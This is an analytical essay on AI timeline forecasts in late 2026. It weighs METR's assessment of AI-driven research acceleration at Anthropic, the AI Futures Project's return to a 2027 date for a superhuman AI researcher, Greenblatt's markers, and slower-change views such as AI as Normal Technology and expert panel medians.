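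Greenblatt first had to decide what would count. Anthropic described AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for weeks. From this he inferred three abilities:

- AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development by itself, at least about as fast as human staff would.
- It can do the same for scientific research that people can carry out remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
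- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there may not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. He also had to guess how confident Anthropic was, and settled on about 50%, because it used "expect" in some statements and only "could" in others.

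To get the intermediate steps, he compressed the sequence in *AI 2027*. He judged that AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, and that the scenario reached powerful AI in September 2027, 27 months after that June. Anthropic's date of March 2027 was only 17 months after October 2025. Progress would therefore have to run at about 1.6 times the scenario's speed, but so far it had been slower than the scenario.

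| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Does virtually all research engineering |
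| February 2027 | Not given here | Does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance. He expected December 2026 to look roughly the way this timeline describes March 2026, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast. His main reason was that METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, far less than AI would need to replace engineers completely. He thought powerful AI this soon would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough.

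Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set these markers, so a missed marker would not refute what Anthropic wrote. The markers also rely on progress being fairly smooth. A sudden breakthrough in January 2027 could in principle produce powerful AI by March even if every earlier marker had been missed.

### How the markers look in November 2026

The markers for task length are hard to check. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons, because real work inside an AI company is harder for AI than METR's test tasks. A one-day (eight-hour) task at Anthropic then corresponds to a METR time horizon of 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 fell somewhat short of this in March 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, though Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos model. Opus 4.6 was still well ahead of the trend Greenblatt had extended.

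The June marker, a two-week task, corresponds to 160 hours. METR's unreliable estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, so the model could have fallen far short of the marker or easily passed it. The September marker is even further beyond what METR's old tasks can measure.

The evidence on speed points to faster progress than the timeline required. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Greenblatt's markers for June and September were about 3 and 5.

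The comparison is rough. METR took the estimates from informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. The staff were describing their own output, whereas Greenblatt meant the value of that help to the company, which can be less if much of the extra output is of little use. He had dismissed another popular measure, the share of code that AI writes, for the same reason. In autumn 2025 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, but employees reported speed-ups of only 20–40%.

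A second comparison gives a similar answer. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers 10 times as fast might make AI progress as a whole only about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derived the same figure of 1.7 from METR's report. If Greenblatt's conversion is right, the speed-up for engineers at Anthropic had by then exceeded his September marker. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

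AI has not met the markers for complete automation. In remarks reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Human researchers still direct the work. AI could in theory still meet the December marker on time, but it would have to go from assisting engineers to replacing them within weeks.

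Greenblatt wrote in advance how he would respond to results like these. If AI made engineers at least 3 times as fast by June 2026 and usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. His median date for full automation of AI research would then be about mid-2029. So even if the first half of the timeline came true, he would still think its end date unlikely, because he expected the remaining steps to take longer than the timeline allowed.

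### Will the last stretch be the longest or the shortest?

Greenblatt gives several reasons why the final steps could be slow. METR compares AI with competent engineers, but replacing all of a company's engineers requires AI that matches the best of them on the hardest tasks. He thinks AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. He also expects complete automation to require many minor skills that most tasks do not, some of which may be especially difficult to train.

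Tests may miss such gaps because they use mostly tidy tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR rated many of its tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI may also improve more slowly at messy work than at tidy work. If so, a trend based on tidy tasks would give too early a date even if the trend held.

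One missing skill can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project has ten parts that each take the same time. If AI makes nine of them 100 times as fast but cannot help with the tenth, the whole project becomes only about 9 times as fast. When AI can speed up the tenth part equally, the project becomes 100 times as fast. Progress can therefore look modest until shortly before the end, and the earlier pace would be a poor guide to what follows.

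The same mechanism could make the last stretch short. Suppose four steps remain, each taking six months at today's speed, and each completed step makes research 1.5 times as fast. The steps then take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, or about 14 months instead of 24. But if the last step is five times as hard as the others, it takes 8.9 months and is the longest of the four, because the work has become harder by more than research has sped up.

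Forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The timeline Greenblatt built for Anthropic leaves about three and a half months between automating research engineering and powerful AI, though he himself thought the gap might be one to four years. Knowing exactly when AI had replaced the engineers would therefore still leave the end date uncertain by several years.

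METR's investigators reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic, which favours a short final stretch. But outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

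## What did Anthropic's faster progress do to the AI 2027 forecast?

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project returned its forecasts to 2027 and named the report as the biggest reason. Whether the change was justified depends on what METR measured and on how the forecasters turned a rate of progress into a date.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

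The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing data, internal surveys and counts of the code that staff and AI produced. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

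METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Some of the highest scores came from models the public had never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-times speed-up in its documentation for a public model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models.

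Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. METR reached this conclusion even though members of its team disagreed on some points, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

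The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI in research, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the growth in scores, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without using AI in its research.

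### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, and many did.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to the report, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

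The blogger thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published AECI scores. That may be right, but readers can't check it, so the weight they give it depends on how far they trust METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because it needs the company's cooperation for access. AI companies don't pay METR, but they give it access to their models and free usage. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

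METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. It said that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR would probably have left these findings out if it had simply wanted to please Anthropic.

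### A steeper line or a single jump?

AECI combines benchmarks whose answers software can check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at real work. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The scores could instead understate the acceleration if Anthropic automates more of its research and progress speeds up further.

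Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates also depend on how one analyses the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart, suggests another explanation in *dprkay's Shortform*. The scores may have jumped when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos model and then risen 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no lasting change in speed, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line fits the data quite well.

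The difference between a one-off jump and a steeper trend matters for forecasts because only the steeper trend makes later progress faster. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If part of that rise was a one-off jump and the lasting speed-up is 1.63 times rather than 1.9 times, the next 29 points will take about 14 months.

Anthropic's index may also differ from Epoch's in what it tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of why the two diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that require a model to act on its own, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. Todd considers coding more important for starting a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. That makes Anthropic's index a good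 indicator of the risk in *AI 2027*, though a poor measure of general AI progress.

### How twice the pace became 1.7

*AI 2027* describes how much AI speeds up AI research, so Lifland and colleagues needed only the part of the acceleration that AI had caused. They estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate. The total pace was 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, which gives 1.72 when added to the old rate of 1.

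The same calculation with other plausible inputs gives very different results.

| Anthropic's pace compared with before | If AI caused 50% of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

For AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, it would have to make each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive, because researchers still have to wait for computing power and because better algorithms account for only part of AI progress.

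Suppose the speed of algorithmic research rises with the square root of the labour put into it, and better algorithms account for half of all progress. If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive, algorithmic research runs 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.15 times as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers almost six times as productive.

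Anthropic's staff reported an even larger gain, twelvefold, but METR treated it as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering the polls. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were that useful.

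Productivity can also be estimated by counting code instead of asking people. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. That assumption is doubtful, since AI can easily write longer code than a person would. Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

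### Ahead on acceleration, behind on capability

Lifland and colleagues calculated that an acceleration of 1.7 put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A cruder calculation gives a lead of about two months. If algorithms supply half of progress, as the scenario assumes, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires algorithmic research to run 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, that multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it reaches 2.4 around the turn of the year, about two months after METR's visit ended. If algorithms supplied only a quarter of progress, the lead would be about four months.

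The lead also disappears at the low end of METR's range. An overall pace of 1.3, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, corresponds to a research multiplier of about 1.5. The fictional company had that multiplier in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than six months behind it.

Even if Anthropic is five months ahead on acceleration, AI can still be behind the scenario on other measures. In July the forecasters estimated that progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, AI would have made about 14 months of the predicted progress in the 19 months from publication to November 2026, putting it nearly five months behind schedule.

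Both can be true if AI at a given level of ability speeds up research more than AI 2027 predicted, since the speed-up could then come early even though the abilities came late. One of the two measurements could also be wrong. The 75% figure covers a range of public indicators, while the 1.7 figure comes from one company's private data. Anthropic's recent internal models could also have closed some of the gap since July.

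### Five simple extrapolations

A superhuman AI researcher is the milestone Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast in November. They began with simple methods that extend a recent trend:

- Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. They extended AI's recent progress in a straight line until its taste was good enough, without assuming that AI would speed up research any further.
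- They extended the productivity gains reported by staff as an exponential curve. The reports may be too optimistic, though the authors also saw reasons to think that an exponential was too cautious.
- Anthropic had published a graph of how much of its research AI could do at different levels of automation. They extended those shares.
- Each extra ECI point seemed to be adding more uplift than the last, and they extended that trend. The result depends on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier.
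- They also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
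| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the five estimates aren't independent. Several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures its own progress would affect all of those. They also assume that the recent trend will last, which would be wrong if much of it was a single jump.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

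The AI Futures Project also has a more detailed model. It draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, and simulates a future for each set of values. In November the team kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's result.

Filtering the simulated futures is a simple way to apply Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model produces 10,000 futures, and in 400 of them AI speeds up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. After the METR report, the forecaster keeps only those 400, or fewer if the match must be close, and checks when a superhuman AI researcher arrives in them. Unlike a simple extrapolation, filtering keeps the connections between quantities. For example, a future with a high speed-up today usually also has AI with good research taste, and will probably speed up further.

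The futures that survived the filter had a median date of February 2027, earlier than any of the simple methods gave. In a typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

The team then also required an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later because the futures that passed only the November test had typically grown faster between May and November. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in those six months multiplies the extra speed by 3.5, while going from 1.1 to 1.7 multiplies it by 7. A future that started from the lower figure is growing faster, so it reaches the milestone sooner.

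Filtering can mislead if the model leaves something out. Suppose some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI came from a successful new training method. The model can reach 1.7 only with very capable AI researchers, so filtering would keep only the futures that have them and make full automation look close. When fewer futures pass the filter, the forecast depends more on the unusual assumptions that produced them. Fewer than one in 25 passed even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one.

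### Where the forecasters' model went wrong

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team's forecast of 16 August, had changed how the model estimated AI's distance from the Automated Coder. The model had previously used METR's time horizons, but the team had come to see these as a weak guide because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough. The team now preferred to use coding uplift, estimating how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles and extending that trend until the uplift is large enough. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

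The forecasters wrote in August that they felt somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely under the forecasters' model.

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure as explanations for its error about November. One of their leading explanations concerns coding ability close to that of the Automated Coder. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This makes the filtered forecast harder to trust, because whatever caused the error may also affect the model's predictions for 2027.

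In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose toy model they used, helps narrow down the error by dividing the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the other two somewhat stronger.

The links are partly alternatives. Someone who doubts that AI has supplied much extra labour still has to explain Anthropic's faster progress, and may have to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected. Davidson's example is reinforcement learning, which seems to have made progress easier for a time without much extra effort.

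### The newer forecast suffered more than the old one

New evidence made an August forecast look out of date in less than three months. Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

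*AI 2027* depicts a superhuman AI researcher arriving in August 2027, which was once more close to when its authors expected one. They subtitled the update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The new evidence supports the scenario's timing of the feedback loop, but has little bearing on China's theft of an AI model or the committee vote. It also doesn't fix the errors in the April 2025 timelines model, even if that model's date turns out to be right.

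The new forecast could itself be too early. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but would still be surprised to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### How strong is evidence with a 4% chance?

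Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-attributable acceleration of at least 1.7 in November. If a rival forecaster had given it 50%, the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 in the rival's favour. With a ratio of 12.5, a reader who had given the rival only a 20% chance of being right would raise that chance to about 76%. But a tester who wanted a false alarm rate of 5% would need a ratio of 20.

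That calculation assumes METR's estimate is correct, but METR could have reported a high figure even if the real acceleration was lower. Suppose an assessment like METR's has an 80% chance of finding an acceleration of at least 1.7 when there is one. The table shows the results for different chances of finding one when there isn't.

| Chance of a false report | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the rival, starting from 20% |
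|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 76% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 57% |
| 15% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 30% |

When an event is very unlikely under a forecast, even a small chance of a false report can mean that most reports of the event would be false. If that chance is 15%, then under the August model METR would report a high figure about 18% of the time, and four out of five of those reports would be wrong. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that a sizable error is possible. The evidence still favours a faster forecast in every row, but perhaps not strongly enough to settle the matter alone.

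According to thezvi, the result was no surprise to anyone who had listened to the companies. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. On this view, forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, because the evidence was already public.

The complaint has some merit, because a forecaster who already believed Anthropic's figures had less to learn from METR. Anthropic's published estimates and METR's 1.9 are also not separate pieces of evidence, because they rely on much of the same AECI data. However, METR had looked into causes that can't be identified from the scores alone, and an outside check on a company's claims about itself is useful even if it confirms them. It is also easy to call a result obvious after it has appeared, so the complaint would be stronger if whoever made it had written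 down a probability beforehand.

### Can one company stand for the field?

Based on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos caused a step up and that progress otherwise continued at its usual rate. thezvi was sceptical of that view but considers it a fair reading of the public data. The internal models make the view much harder to defend.

Those internal models are the right ones to compare with *AI 2027*, because the scenario follows a single leading company that uses its newest systems for research before anyone else can buy them. If one company has started such a feedback loop, it matters little that public models look ordinary. But the internal models were not always far ahead of the public ones. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6–1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current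 rate.

A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. Naam argues that this explains much of Anthropic's public acceleration. Suppose the field's best models improve at a constant rate, and a company that starts three months behind catches up within a year. It makes 15 months of progress in 12, which is 1.25 times the field's pace, even though the field hasn't accelerated. For catching up to explain the full 1.9, Anthropic would have had to gain about 11 months on its rivals in a year. That seems unlikely given Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Catching up could therefore explain some of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

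Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But the more of the acceleration these inputs explain, the less of it can be attributed to AI. New methods can also speed up progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

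Other companies have made similar claims without a similar audit. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. It also reports that Google's chief executive expected further acceleration over the next year. These remarks suggest that Anthropic isn't the only company making faster progress, but they include no figure to compare with METR's 1.9.

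### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam mainly objects that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI published data in September and November on how often its models succeed at tasks its researchers give them, and Google published a similar chart for one period. Naam estimates from these that Google's models complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's complete 80% of those that would take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of tasks that models can complete at this rate by more than 100 times, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts.

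Part of the gap comes from how task time is defined. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the project, and an expert might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. AI 2027 used METR's kind of task and acknowledged that real work could be different. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a gap of more than tenfold.

Naam's figures are strong evidence that AI can't yet be relied on to do long research tasks unsupervised, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds research up. A researcher who can check answers quickly may gain a lot from a tool that often fails. People also tend to give better tools harder problems, which would hold down the success rate as the models improve. METR found that Anthropic's staff were using AI mostly as an assistant, so it could speed up their work a lot even if it were reliable only on short tasks. The data also come from companies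 other than Anthropic, which Naam criticizes for not publishing its own.

The distinction matters most for the end of the scenario, where AI has to do the research without people. Davidson regards the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power rules out the most pessimistic theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. But a shortage of computing power could still begin to matter later, and some improvements may work only in larger models than companies can yet train.

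In a revised version of his post on 18 November, Davidson added that his conclusion about timing depends on taking the METR report at face value. He was less convinced than the AI Futures Project seemed to be that there would be an intelligence explosion, and considered the question still open. Even without one, he expected fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

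## Do fast gains refute forecasts of slow change?

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of METR's report. The report has less clear implications for people who expect AI to change the world slowly. Many of them never claimed that laboratories would make slow progress, and some of their forecasts extend decades ahead, so a single year can rarely settle who is right.

### Why better models barely test "normal technology"

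*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known forecast of slow change, came out two weeks after *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its biggest economic and social effects to take decades. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

They divide the path from research to social change into stages, each with its own speed limit:

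- Invention: researchers develop methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable.
- Innovation: companies turn those methods into products.
- Adoption: people decide to use the products and learn how.
- Diffusion: organizations, and sometimes laws, change to make good use of them.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was in invention, one of the four stages. If the stages took 2, 2, 8 and 15 years in sequence, a new method would take 27 years to have its full effect, and inventing it twice as fast would save only one year. Real stages overlap, but the slow ones still affect the total time most.

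Some of the limits lie outside the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in the real world before their developers can learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers should not doubt the normal-technology view because of a new breakthrough, or find it more convincing just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. This is consistent, but it means that the kind of evidence that arrives fastest should barely change readers' confidence in the main claim.

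Their opponents think that AI will eventually remove the limits on the later stages. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and will end up so capable that calculations about what it can't do become irrelevant. If so, laboratory gains count against slow change, but only indirectly, by bringing that point closer.

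### What would count against it

Evidence about how people use AI is a more direct test of forecasts of slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024.

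They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), could help test the forecasting claim.

The rest of their view is harder to test. The AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could lead to very different futures, including the one *AI 2027* describes. They call their core claim "very weak" and say it seems almost tautological to people who already share it. Because a weak claim is more likely to be true, it is less impressive when it turns out to be right.

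Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. If self-improving AI transformed the economy within two years, that would refute the 2025 claim, while the 2026 claim would arguably no longer apply.

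Narayanan maintains the stronger claim, however. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart showing the share of its research that AI could do. Narayanan responded that even full automation of tasks would not suddenly change most cognitive jobs, because people would still do the work that nobody can specify precisely. He added that self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he still expects AI's effects to take decades.

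Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder-sounding claim in the title of a June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", which they list in *At a glance*. The title sets no end date for its prediction, so events could refute it but never confirm it.

Economists disagree about how likely the discontinuity is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by Imas and Garicano, who find that each step of AI progress costs more than the last and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to apparently solving a famous open problem.

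### An economy that fits both forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that businesses and consumers are buying AI faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

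But Todd sees no large effects on GDP or employment yet. In software, where adoption has gone furthest, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

Revenue is better evidence against slow diffusion than test scores are, because customers must decide the product is worth paying for. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output, so a few industries could spend that much while most workplaces barely change.

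The lack of an economic transformation by 2026 is weak evidence for either Narayanan and Kapoor or the AI 2027 team, because neither expected one by then. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk (2025), sets out their differences. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth from year to year.

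Data on AI use could soon be more informative. Suppose the share of work tasks done with AI follows an S-shaped curve, which is common for new technologies, and starts from 5.7% at the end of 2025. If the ratio of tasks with AI to tasks without it doubles every year, the share will be about 19% after two years and 50% after four. If the ratio grows by a quarter a year, the share will be 9% after two years and won't reach 50% for almost 13. Figures for the end of 2027 should help distinguish fast adoption from slow, although people can use AI for half their tasks without their employers changing how work is done.

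### An expert median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters for predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies warned of. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so views ranged widely around the medians.

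The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The institute collected these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

Given that assumption, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

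The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would delay it. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, years before any system met this definition.

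The question also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first does. Readers, including titotal, had earlier found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a question about what panellists would say, and the institute corrected it.

### Short-term misses and the distant date

The same experts were too cautious about the near future. In the spring survey, they expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

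The median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months. To grow from 3.4 to 8 hours by the start of 2030, it would have to double only every 29 months. These medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no single expert believed both, but together they imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026.

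The panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the median expert expected about two. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The set of problems changes over time, which may explain the difference.

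How much this affects the 2050 date depends on why the experts were wrong. Suppose an expert in 2025 expected AI to take five years to master such tests and another 20 years to become good enough for every office job. If AI masters the tests in one year, and the rest still takes 20, AGI will arrive in 2046 instead of 2050. If the expert underestimated the speed of both stages by a factor of five, it will arrive in 2030. The test results alone can't show which correction is right.

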